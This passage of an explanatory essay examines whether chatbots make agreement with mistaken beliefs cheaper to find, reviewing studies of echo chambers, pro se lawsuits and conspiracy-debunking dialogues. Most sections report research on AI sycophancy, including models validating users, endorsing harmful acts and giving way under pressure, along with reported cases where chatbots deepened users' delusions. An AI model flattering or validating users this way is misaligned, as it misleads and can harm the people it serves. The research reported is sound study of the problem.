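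However, agreement may not be the reason. In one experiment in the review, Twitter users became more polarized after seeing opposing views. In another, two months of opposing news on Facebook made people less hostile. If disagreement can polarize people, a rise in polarization is weak evidence that they can more easily find others who agree with them. Similarly, *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of mathematical models, concludes that echo chambers and polarization tend to appear together without one necessarily causing the other. Both will emerge if people prefer like-minded company and become more extreme when others agree with them.

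Like-minded company may affect people's sense of belonging more than their beliefs. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* links using the site to a rise of 0.11 standard deviations in sense of belonging to a community, but only 0.03 in polarization.

Making agreement easier to find probably had at most a modest effect on common political beliefs. This makes sense because someone whose view 40% of the country shares could always find people who agreed easily. Most of these studies measure how far apart people's opinions are, not how often they are mistaken, and a population can become less polarized while holding more false beliefs. The Facebook experiment did include questions about false claims, and found no change there either.

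### Free access that few people used

All this assumes that people will use information once it is easy to get. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested that assumption in Beijing, where the government blocks many foreign news sites. Most of the details here come from an earlier draft, Chen and Yang (2018).

The two economists recruited about 1,800 students at two universities and gave some of them, chosen at random, 18 months of free access to a tool that gets around the censorship. The tool normally cost $25 a month, took less than a minute to set up and then worked automatically. Only 53% of students who received just the tool ever activated it, despite six reminders, while 86% of students who won a free account on a video-streaming site activated theirs within a week. Active users of the tool spent their time on sites such as Google, YouTube and Facebook, and fewer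 than 5% of them regularly read foreign news.

Another group of students got the tool and, for two months, newsletters about blocked news sites. The newsletters had little effect. The students then got four quizzes, each worth $2.50, with answers they could find in the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. They began to spend about 5.6 minutes a week on its site, and most of the increase lasted for the remaining year or so after the payments stopped. When the free access ran out, about 23% of these newly exposed students paid to keep it.

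Reading the news changed the students' minds. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from Stanford University, reports that newly exposed students trusted the Chinese government 21% less than students who weren't exposed. The newly exposed students also became more pessimistic about the economy.

In terms of Ruth's search, the free tool made asking nearly effortless, but many students didn't bother because they thought they had little to gain. Chen and Yang argue that students underestimated the value of foreign news until they had read some. Fear of the government is a less likely explanation, because students kept reading after the quizzes ended, and most of those who used the tool visited pornographic sites with it even though they knew it logged their browsing.

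Chen and Yang didn't offer a tool to the 331 recruits who already used one to get around the censorship, so the experiment left out the people who had wanted access most. The rest resemble Ruth's neighbour, who is only mildly curious about adrenal fatigue. Making it free to ask might have little effect on him until an advertisement or a friend gives him a reason to, whereas Ruth needs no encouragement. The students also weren't necessarily looking for confirmation. About 69% had said at the start that they didn't completely trust the central government, so foreign news might have confirmed some students' suspicions and conflicted with other students' loyalties.

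### Strangers who may disagree

Forums made agreement easier to find, but finding it still takes effort. Ruth has to write out her symptoms, wait for replies and risk embarrassing herself in front of strangers. She also can't choose who answers on an open forum. One reply might come from a woman who takes adrenal extract and is convinced it works, and the next from a nurse, or from a man who was sure he had adrenal fatigue until a doctor found his sleep apnoea. Cinelli and colleagues found that even Reddit users with relatively extreme leanings tended to interact with the majority. The unwelcome replies also stay on the page beside the welcome ones, so they are harder for Ruth to forget than something a doctor told her in March, and her husband can read them too.

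How much this protects Ruth depends on who can reply. The people in Bell's study wrote their own web pages, where strangers couldn't add objections. The Californian parents traded the names of sympathetic doctors in closed Facebook groups. If Ruth joins a closed group for people with adrenal fatigue, nearly everyone she meets there will already believe the condition is real.

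## What AI changes about the cost of an agreeing opinion

To join a closed group for people with adrenal fatigue, Ruth would have to find it and introduce herself. With a chatbot she can skip both steps. She can also ask about beliefs that no group has formed around, such as one man's belief that he was right to stop speaking to his sister.

### Six parts of the cost

Search cost has several parts, and AI doesn't lower them all equally.

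| Part of the cost | Another doctor | Another question to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | 100 dollars in Ruth's case | Nothing, or a subscription she already pays |
| Time | Waiting, travel and the appointment | About a minute |
| Finding someone who will agree | Guesswork, or a list of sympathetic practitioners | A request for the case in favour |
| Embarrassment | A "no" from someone in the same room | No person present |
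| Other people's memory of refusals | A medical file and a husband who was told | A blank new chat, unless a memory feature is on |
| Building an argument | Her own reading and thinking | A finished argument on request |

The fee matters most to people who can't afford it. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic analysed conversations with its own chatbot, Claude, and found users who said they had turned to AI because they couldn't afford or get access to a professional. AI advice could be a large gain for someone like Paul, who has never managed to get an additional opinion.

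Doctors have views of their own, so Ruth has to look for one who agrees with her. With a chatbot, she only has to ask for the case in favour.

It is also easier to keep a chatbot from knowing about earlier refusals. Ruth's doctors can read her file, and her husband remembers what she told him in March, but a new chat normally starts blank. A memory feature could preserve the refusals or make new ones less likely. *Playing with the dials of belief*, a paper on how chatbot design could affect what people believe, argues that memory makes themes recur across sessions and brings answers closer to the user's own perspective. The doctors who refused Ruth wrote her medical file, but a chatbot's memory of her might consist mainly of her own account of her illness.

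Building an argument was the part of the work that earlier technology reduced least. A search engine could find Ruth an article in favour of adrenal fatigue because somebody had already written one, but nobody has written about the man's quarrel with his sister. He can now describe it to a chatbot and get a reasoned case for his side in seconds.

People are presumably also less embarrassed to ask a chatbot, but this is hard to measure because a transcript doesn't show whether they would have been ashamed to ask a doctor the same question.

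Some things are as hard to get as before. A chatbot can't sign a school exemption or prescribe an opioid, so people who want either still need a doctor. Ruth's husband might also be less impressed by a chatbot's "yes" than by a doctor's.

### A low price and a high chance of "yes"

In the simple model, Ruth asks again as long as *pV* is greater than *c*. Suppose a chatbot's "yes" is worth only 50 dollars to her, a tenth as much as a doctor's, and each question takes a minute of her time, which she values at 33 cents. She then has reason to ask whenever *p* is above 0.0067, or about one chance in 150, compared with one in five for doctors.

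But people don't search for as long as the model predicts. Chen and Heese's dictators could draw balls for free, and the median dictator still stopped after five. If Ruth also loses interest after five questions, her chance of seeing a "yes" by then is 10% when each question has a 2% chance of getting one, and 67% when each has a 20% chance. Once asking is nearly free, *p*, the chance of a "yes" per question, can matter more than any further fall in *c*.

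Sycophancy raises *p*, the chance that a search finds an agreeing opinion, and so can a one-sided question. Either could make a quick search likely to succeed when it would otherwise usually fail.

### Ten questions to one model

Those percentages assume that each answer is independent of the others, which may not be true. Suppose 100 people with different mistaken beliefs each ask the same chatbot about their belief, and ten get a "yes". Every belief may have had a 10% chance of endorsement, because models usually choose their words partly at random. If so, and everyone asks ten times, about 65 of the 100 will get at least one "yes". Or the model may reliably endorse the same ten beliefs and reject the other 90. In that case, only ten people will ever get a "yes", and Ruth learns nothing new by asking again after her first "no".

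A study that asks each question once can't distinguish these two possibilities, although they have opposite implications for the hypothesis. If the model is consistent, free repetition doesn't harm the 90 or help the ten.

Ruth can make a consistent model's answers vary by changing its input. She can reword her question, since wording affected the answers in the tests by Wong and colleagues. She can also open a new chat. Anthropic notes that Claude's answers tend to stay consistent within a conversation, so an earlier "no" probably makes another more likely, and a new chat removes that earlier answer. Or she can switch to another company's model, though different models share many of their errors, so the second opinion isn't fully independent.

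None of this adds evidence about her adrenal glands. If one wording in ten gets a "yes", Ruth has mostly learned about that wording. But the result of her search depends almost entirely on the most favourable answer she can find, just as a bank shopping for credit ratings needed only one good rating to publish.

### How people word their questions

People may reveal more of their own opinions to a chatbot than to a search engine. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) reports an early test of this, in two experiments with 272 people. Participants researched a political question, such as whether the US government should cancel student debt, and then wrote a short essay. In the first experiment, some used an ordinary search engine and others a chatbot built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Both tools drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents.

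The researchers subtracted the share of each person's queries that went against their existing view from the share that favoured it. The difference was 1.5 percentage points with the search engine and 15 or 16 with the chatbot, depending on whether it listed its sources. One chatbot user began by calling American colleges overpriced and greedy, then asked whether that wasn't the real issue.

That doesn't prove that chatbot users were more biased overall, and the essays were equally one-sided in both groups. Search engine users also chose which results to open, and on average they opened 4.5 articles on their own side and 3.3 on the other. Chatbot users may have shown in their questions some of the bias that search engine users showed in their clicks.

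In the second experiment, the researchers made the chatbot take sides. When it supported the participant's view, the difference was 43 points, compared with 16 for the neutral version. A chatbot's agreement may therefore make the next question more one-sided, which makes further agreement more likely. But participants typically made only three or four queries, and none of them had chosen a chatbot that agreed with them.

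### How far wording moves the answer

In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) studied how AI models respond to users' stated beliefs. They wrote 160 prompts on ten topics, ranging from abortion to whether gravity makes things fall, and gave each one to six models ten times. Every prompt stated a personal belief, such as "I personally believe that abortion is totally justified", and ended with a yes-or-no question. Half of the prompts also asked for reasons either supporting or challenging the belief.

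By a calculation from the published rates, asking for support instead of a challenge raised the chance of an answer in favour of the belief by 19 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 70 points with Gemini 3 Pro. The other four models fell in between. Even geometry was affected, as some models justified denying that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees with the true but misleading point that they don't on a curved surface.

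Stating the belief without asking for support had much less effect. It moved the answers towards the user's belief by at most 13 points, with Qwen 2.5, and slightly away from it with Llama 3.3. The effect was statistically significant for four of the ten topics. Adas and colleagues conclude that models can reinforce subtle biases, but their evidence is much stronger for blunt requests. A higher reasoning setting made no real difference in the three models that offered one.

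Blunt requests might also be less useful to Ruth, because Kunda's illusion of objectivity is hard to keep up after she has typed "support my view". She might find a "yes" to a neutral question far more convincing. Her husband, though, will see the reasons but not the request that produced them.

### Arguing with the answer

Ruth can stay in the old chat and argue instead of opening a new one. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, a study for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Jiang, Guo and colleagues gave each of 266 Americans a controversial topic. About two-thirds debated it for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue against their view. The rest read a fixed statement of the opposing case.

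The people who debated changed their minds no more than the people who read the statement, within the margin of error. But the model's position, as rated by the model after the conversation, moved an average of 1.2 points on a five-point scale. It moved 1.5 points when the researchers also gave the model personal details about the participant, though the difference between the two averages could easily be chance. Shifts were most likely after a participant told a personal story.

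The model's instructions had placed it near the far end of the scale, so almost any movement had to be towards the participant. Some of that movement may have been a reasonable response to a good argument. On average, the model ended up nearer the middle than the participant's side. Still, if a chatbot disagrees with Ruth and she argues until its answers become neutral, she can tell her husband that even the AI wasn't sure.

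Researchers at the University of Arizona applied pressure more directly by repeating false statements to seven models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1. According to the university's own account, Kelley's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven did worse on obscure topics. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement within a conversation, so a user who stops at the first "yes" could get agreement from them too.

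Several generations of models have appeared since then, so those results are weak evidence of how often current models give way. The weakness on obscure topics may last longer, which is worrying for personal beliefs, because a model's training data will include a lot about adrenal glands but nothing about why one man's sister stopped calling.

### What chat logs show about repeated asking

In real conversations in 2026, sycophancy still appeared to be more common when users pushed back. Anthropic randomly sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, most often about health (27%). An automated grader judged Claude's answers sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't.

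Pushing back may not have caused the difference. Users pushed back more often in conversations about relationships (21%, against an average of 15% elsewhere), which also had a high rate of sycophancy (25%). A user may also be right to push back, as Paul would be if he pointed out that his doctor had never run the stimulation test. A Claude model graded Claude's conversations, although staff at Anthropic, which makes Claude, checked a small sample by hand.

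In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for more serious problems: conversations that could leave someone with a distorted view of reality, or in which someone handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Milder cases were more common, and about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe problem.

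When Claude's answers distorted reality, they most often did so by validating what the user already believed. Outright invention was much rarer. In some groups of severe cases, people kept asking "am I wrong" or "am I crazy?" over dozens of messages and seldom disputed the answers. These findings come from a selected set of conversations, so they don't mean that most users behave this way.

This behaviour also differs somewhat from what the hypothesis predicts. Ruth stops searching once she gets a "yes", because she has what she wanted, but these people kept asking after they got one. In conversations about being followed or watched, the suspicions often grew more elaborate with each confirmation, so each new question covered something the last answer had not. Reassurance may wear off, or it may raise new doubts. Either way, making questions easy to ask could do harm by letting people accumulate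 agreement, even if they never have to search past a refusal.

There seems to be hardly any direct evidence on people who get a "no" from a chatbot and then try again in a new chat. For privacy reasons, Sharma, McCain and colleagues could look only at single transcripts. Anthropic kept one conversation per user from its sample of a million, leaving about 639,000. The roughly 361,000 it set aside came from people already in the sample, some of whom may have been asking the same question again. Anthropic also found that 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned other sources of support, such as friends or professionals, but it didn't report how many of those sources had already disagreed with them.

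The companies have the records to fill this gap. A useful study would link each user's chats, find repeated questions, and check whether people are more likely to ask again after a "no" than after a "yes". It would also need to separate people like Ruth from people like Paul, perhaps using questions with known answers.

### Lawsuits without a lawyer

Court records document persistence better than the data chatbot companies publish. Before AI, someone with a grievance would normally take it to a lawyer, who could turn down a hopeless case. Suing without one in a US federal court meant working out which court had authority, which law applied and what facts to set out, which most people couldn't do. The filing fee is still $405, but AI has made the complaint much easier to write.

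Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) found that, excluding cases brought by prisoners, about 11% of federal civil cases involved someone without a lawyer each year from 2005 to 2022. By 2025, the share had risen to 16.8%, and the number of these cases from an average of about 23,000 a year to 41,490. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) counts 29,323 in 2026 by May.

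Nearly all the growth came from people bringing cases, while the number of people defending themselves without a lawyer fell slightly. The growth was also concentrated in simpler cases, such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is much of the work. Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year, including complaints written by lawyers. It flagged 1% in 2023 and 18% in early 2026.

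Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that none of this proves AI caused the rise. Shah and Levy accept that they can't identify a causal effect, because everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time. But AI is the most plausible explanation, because the share had been flat for nearly two decades and then rose in almost every state, mainly in the kinds of case where AI should help most.

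These cases nearly test the most important premise, that the old costs stopped mistaken searches more often than useful ones. If those costs had mainly kept out bad lawsuits, the average lawsuit should have become worse once suing got easier. Shah and Levy looked at cases that involved people without lawyers and ended within 180 days. Judges dismissed about 60% of them before AI chatbots and 63% afterwards. Settlements went from about 20% to 23%, and clear wins stayed below 1%. Quarterly dismissals rose from roughly 1,200 to more than 2,500, and settlements from about 390 to more than 900.

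The difficulty of suing seems to have kept out cases worth settling about as often as hopeless ones. That is evidence against the premise, at least for courts, but it isn't conclusive. A defendant may settle a weak case to avoid the expense of fighting it, and AI might make weak claims look better on paper.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports less encouraging results. The study flagged complaints whose style suggested AI drafting, based on even sentence lengths, typical AI vocabulary and a wide range of words. Among free-form complaints filed since ChatGPT's release, the flagged ones cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4. They were also more likely to come from people with no earlier case in the sample (79% against 70%). But among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61% of the flagged ones and 54% of the others. There were too few judgments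 to tell whether plaintiffs with flagged complaints won more or less often.

The two studies can both be right. The style test flagged a minority of complaints, so a somewhat worse record among them would barely change the overall figures. It probably also picked out the least careful users of AI, who pasted in whole documents, and missed people who used a chatbot to check a deadline or find the right statute. But the extra citations illustrate how, when arguments become easy to produce, a complaint can look much better supported without being any more likely to succeed.

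Neither study shows how many of these plaintiffs had already heard "no" from a lawyer and how many never asked one. Money may not have been the main obstacle for the newcomers, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42% to 36%.

They also differ from Ruth because a judge eventually examines their claim, whereas nobody has to review Ruth's decision if a chatbot agrees with her and she orders adrenal extract online. The judge can still reject a claim that the chatbot supported. According to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017. But relying on judges puts some of the burden on other people. Shah and Levy found that the average self-represented case now generates 23 entries in the court record in its first 180 days, up from 17.

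### Disagreement is cheap too

The main objection to the hypothesis is that AI makes opposing arguments as easy to get as supporting ones. Ruth can ask for the case against adrenal fatigue as easily as the case for it. The models that Adas and colleagues tested often followed requests to challenge the user as well as requests to support the user. People who want to find the weak points in their own beliefs can do so more easily than before.

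The objection is sound, but before AI, agreement and disagreement were not equally easy to get. Ruth got a "no" from her own doctor in one visit, while a "yes" was much harder to find. AI therefore does more to reduce the effort of getting the answer she wants. The opposite is true for someone whose family and friends all distrust vaccines. Agreement was always easy to find, while asking a doctor might have felt disloyal, so AI does more to make a "no" easier to get. By this reasoning, AI might weaken mistaken beliefs that a whole community shares while strengthening those that one person holds alone.

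Opposing arguments that are easy to get can weaken people's beliefs once they read them. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, a model argued against a conspiracy theory or other unfounded belief that each participant held, and their confidence in it fell. But the researchers had decided which side the model would take. People may also discount a source they distrust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that, in short conversations about economic misconceptions, the model was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Ruth could likewise dismiss a chatbot as a mouthpiece for conventional medicine.

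People don't often ask for the other side unprompted. In the first experiment by Sharma, Liao and Xiao, about 20% of queries favoured the participant's own view and 5% favoured the opposite one. The remaining three-quarters favoured neither, so what people learned from them depended on what the system gave them. A company's choices have the most influence over these queries, because the answer to a neutral-sounding question can include or omit a dispute.

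A chatbot may help people by giving them information they would never have requested. In the second experiment by Sharma, Liao and Xiao, a chatbot that argued against the participants did little to change what they asked next, but they wrote more balanced essays than people who used a neutral version. The share of sentences supporting their own side exceeded the share supporting the other side by 16 percentage points, compared with 35 in the neutral group, though the difference was only borderline significant.

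Ruth is much more likely to ask which symptoms adrenal fatigue causes than to ask for the best case against it. If the answer adds that sleep apnoea causes many of the same symptoms and that a sleep study can detect it, she will have a reason to doubt her diagnosis without having looked for one.

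## What agreeing AI answers do to people's beliefs

Suppose instead that the chatbot leaves out sleep apnoea and tells Ruth only how well her symptoms fit adrenal fatigue. Every sentence in its answer could be true, but how much more confident it should make her depends on how the chatbot chose those facts, which she can't see.

### Facts that follow the question

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as biased sampling. In their model, a person forms a hypothesis from one piece of evidence and tells a chatbot about it. An impartial chatbot would ignore the hypothesis and reply with a fact drawn from the world as it is, while a sycophantic one replies with the kind of fact that would turn up if the hypothesis were true. The person doesn't know that the reply depends on their hypothesis, so they treat it as independent evidence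 and revise their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability.

Suppose 100 tired patients each think there is a 60% chance that they have adrenal fatigue and a 40% chance that they have sleep apnoea. Sixty ask a chatbot about adrenal fatigue and 40 ask about sleep apnoea. Each gets one fact in reply and assumes that such facts point to the true cause 80% of the time. But this chatbot's facts point 80% of the time to whichever cause the patient asked about. So 48 of the 60 who asked about adrenal fatigue, and 8 of the 40 who asked about sleep apnoea, get a fact pointing to adrenal fatigue. Those 56 patients become 86% sure that they have it, while the other 44 become 73% sure that they have sleep apnoea.

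Everyone is now surer of a diagnosis, but the average belief in adrenal fatigue is still 60%. It would be 60% whichever illness the patients had, because their actual illness didn't affect which facts the chatbot gave them. If they all had sleep apnoea and the chatbot were impartial, 80 of the 100 would get a fact pointing to sleep apnoea, and the average belief in adrenal fatigue would fall to 39%.

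Batista and Griffiths prove that, in general, the chatbot's facts don't change the average belief. If *d*₀ is the first evidence and *d*₁ is the chatbot's fact, the average of p(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) across people equals p(*h* | *d*₀) for every hypothesis *h*. People raise each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly they believe it, so each fact turns up exactly as often as they expected and can't shift beliefs on average. But each person keeps getting facts that suit their own hypothesis. A patient who asks about adrenal fatigue five times will typically get four supporting facts and one opposing fact, which leaves her 99% sure. If search costs had stopped her after one supporting fact, she would have been 86% sure.

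The result about the average fails if people always ask about the likelier hypothesis. All 100 patients would then ask about adrenal fatigue, 80 would get a fact in its favour, and the average belief in it would rise to 74%. Ruth only asks about adrenal fatigue, so a chatbot that agrees with people like her could make their beliefs less accurate.

These patients make the mistake of selection neglect without knowing that a selection took place, and they don't need to want a particular diagnosis to make it. If this account is right, agreeing answers could mislead Ruth's neighbour, who is only curious, as well as Ruth.

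### A guessing game with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a natural guess is "numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence. The researchers assigned each person to one of five versions of the chatbot.

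| Version | What the chatbot supplied | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Sequences that fit the rule but broke the guess, such as 2-8-14 | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Enthusiastic praise, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Sequences that fit both the rule and the guess, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% |
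| Default | Its ordinary behaviour, with no instructions about sequences | 5.9% |

Confidence rose by an average of 9.5 points with the confirming version and 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming version and by 56.8 with random sequences. The 56.8-point fall was sensible, because even in that group seven people in ten hadn't found the rule.

The gap in discovery rates between the random and default versions is far too large to be chance, but the gap between the confirming and disconfirming versions could be chance (p = 0.14). Random sequences may have helped more than disconfirming ones because a disconfirming sequence such as 2-8-14 still fits a narrow rule, like equal steps. People who got praise found the rule at least as often as people with the default chatbot, so the praise did not visibly reduce discovery.

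In the random group, 16.1% of people dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, and people who were confused may have been the most likely to leave. This doesn't overturn the main result. If 16% of the random group had also left without making a final guess, and all of them would have failed, about 25% of the group would still have found the rule. If the missing people's confidence hadn't changed, the average fall in confidence would still have been about 48 points.

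A bigger limitation is that people have no personal stake in which rule governs three numbers. The default chatbot was also being used in an unusual way, to run a game. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have treated each guess as something to check, and so offered examples that fit the guess.

### Longer conversations and reported delusions

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations of 100 exchanges between a user and a chatbot. The user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one, and in each round she voices an opinion in line with her current belief. The chatbot sometimes replies impartially and otherwise gives whatever reply best supports the opinion she just voiced, whether or not the reply is true. A conversation counts as a catastrophic spiral if she ever becomes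 99% sure of the false claim.

This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that always agreed. Even one agreeing reply in ten raised the rate. A chatbot that made false statements at random also misled users, but less often, because its errors didn't depend on their opinions.

Limiting the chatbot to true statements reduced the spirals but didn't end them, since it could still choose which truths to mention. Telling users that the chatbot might be sycophantic had a similar effect. This second result is less alarming than the paper's title suggests. If a user starts undecided, reasons perfectly and correctly allows for sycophancy, Bayes' rule ensures that she becomes 99% sure of something false in at most about one conversation in 100, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thinks possible. The large risks in the simulation arise when users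 assume that the chatbot is impartial.

Real users may not correctly allow for a chatbot's flattery even when they suspect it. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who came to believe within weeks of talking to a chatbot that he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine on its advice and cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but carried on. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases. This count doesn't show how common they are, because the project learns only of cases that come to light. Some of these people might also have developed delusions anyway.

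### Who was in the right

The man who stopped speaking to his sister wants a moral judgment more than a fact. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how 11 models respond to people like him. They gave the models 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

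The paper's best-known result is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but the 49 is a gap in percentage points. For 3,027 general requests for advice, an appendix to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues gives a human approval rate of 39.1% and model rates between 77% and 94%. The models averaged about 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than double it. A relative increase of 48% would give only 58%. No relative increase can be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the human rate was zero by design. The 49 appears to be the average of the paper's three figures, 48, 51 and 47. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* says that models affirmed people "48 percent more than humans did" on the advice questions, which makes the gap sound much smaller than it was.

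Cheng and colleagues based these approval rates only on answers that explicitly approved or disapproved, which left out 57% to 86% of each model's answers and 68% of the human ones. If every answer counts, the same table implies that the models approved 25% of the time and disapproved 3% of the time, while humans approved 12% of the time and disapproved 19%. So a person asking for advice was about six times as likely to get an explicit "no" from a human as from a model. The many neutral answers may not have made up for how rarely the models disapproved, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took a neutral response as approval.

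They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel, for instance over not inviting a sibling to a party, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had told one version of the chatbot to regard the user's behaviour as justified and another to regard it as unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people with the agreeing version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger among people who imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants whose chatbot had agreed with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those whose chatbot had disapproved.

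These effects were similar whether participants thought the advice came from a human or an AI, even though they trusted the AI less. A warmer tone didn't matter either. The content of the answers may have mattered more, because fewer than 10% of the agreeing chatbot's replies mentioned the other person's perspective.

The experiments had no neutral group, so criticism may account for part of the gap. The live experiment also can't show that the people who were more certain were wrong. For example, the man's sister may have treated him terribly.

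### Agreement compared with a chat about pets

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) did include a neutral group in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people, and Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version that affirmed their view, some with a version that questioned it, and some with a version that had no special instructions. The rest talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

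Talking with the agreeing chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and talking with the disagreeing one had the opposite effect. Agreement therefore seems to strengthen beliefs by itself, which Cheng and colleagues' experiments couldn't show.

The third experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts on one side of the issue, while others only agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. This fits the results of the number game, where the choice of sequences seemed to matter more than the praise. It also fits Williams's idea that people need reasons before they can believe what they want.

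But the stronger attitudes came from chatbots that the researchers had told to agree. According to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the Rathje experiments found no effect from standard models.

### When a slanted adviser still helps

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* directly compares people who use an ordinary chatbot with people who use none. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a list of 30, such as how much of three dollars to give a stranger or how much to invest in shares. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or discussed the choice with a chatbot for two and a half to four minutes.

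Of the considerations this chatbot raised, 62% supported the user's leaning. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise the same consideration with users whose leaning it supported than with users whose leaning it didn't, so the imbalance wasn't just because people leaned towards the better option.

Even so, the conversations brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. The two groups' average decisions were 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chatbot and about 0.81 apart with one. Of the 249 experts the researchers had surveyed, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the groups further apart.

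This is likely because 38% of the considerations still went against the user's leaning, and some were presumably new to them. The groups moved closer together when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments or stated more objective facts. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot also made people more accurate. Another possibility is that users expect some flattery and discount it, which would fit the finding that people who used AI less than once a week moved less.

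When the researchers told the chatbot to be more supportive, the share of favourable considerations rose to 77% and the benefit of ordinary AI advice disappeared. The two groups ended up about as far apart as they would have been without a chatbot.

The result probably extends beyond the models in the experiment. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including leading ones available in September 2026, and all of them gave more supporting than opposing considerations. But about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and sycophancy had not trended upward since 2024.

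Many of these decisions, such as estimating a stranger's tax bill, were about things participants had little invested in. Ruth has already defended her belief to a doctor, so she might give less attention to the 38%.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

People who believe in conspiracy theories are more like Ruth in this respect. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers talked with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against a theory they held using evidence tailored to their reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect persisted two months later. Psychologists had often assumed that such beliefs resist evidence because they meet emotional needs.

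Later studies have extended the result. In the experiment in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, it also held when people thought they were talking to a human. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, apply the method to events that are still developing. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, report a reduction for theories about health, the subject closest to Ruth's, and conclude that it happens despite people knowing they are talking to an AI.

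In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the original experiment and then removed the possible causes of its effect one at a time. Across two experiments, 2,193 believers rated their confidence in a theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The standard conversation lowered their confidence from about 80 by 10.9 points in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second. People who talked about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, moved by only 1.4 points.

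Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference. Neither did presenting the conversation as a debate, halving the length of the replies, or telling the model to inform rather than persuade. These comparisons could reliably detect only effects of about six or seven points, so they could have missed moderate differences. But when the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, the reduction shrank to 3.8 points. A single written message, with no conversation, produced about 79% of the full effect.

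Most people still believed the theory afterwards. In the second experiment, 23% of those who began above the midpoint of the scale ended below it after the standard conversation, compared with 1.5% of the control group. In the first experiment, belief also fell by about 8 points on average among people who considered the theory very important to their view of the world.

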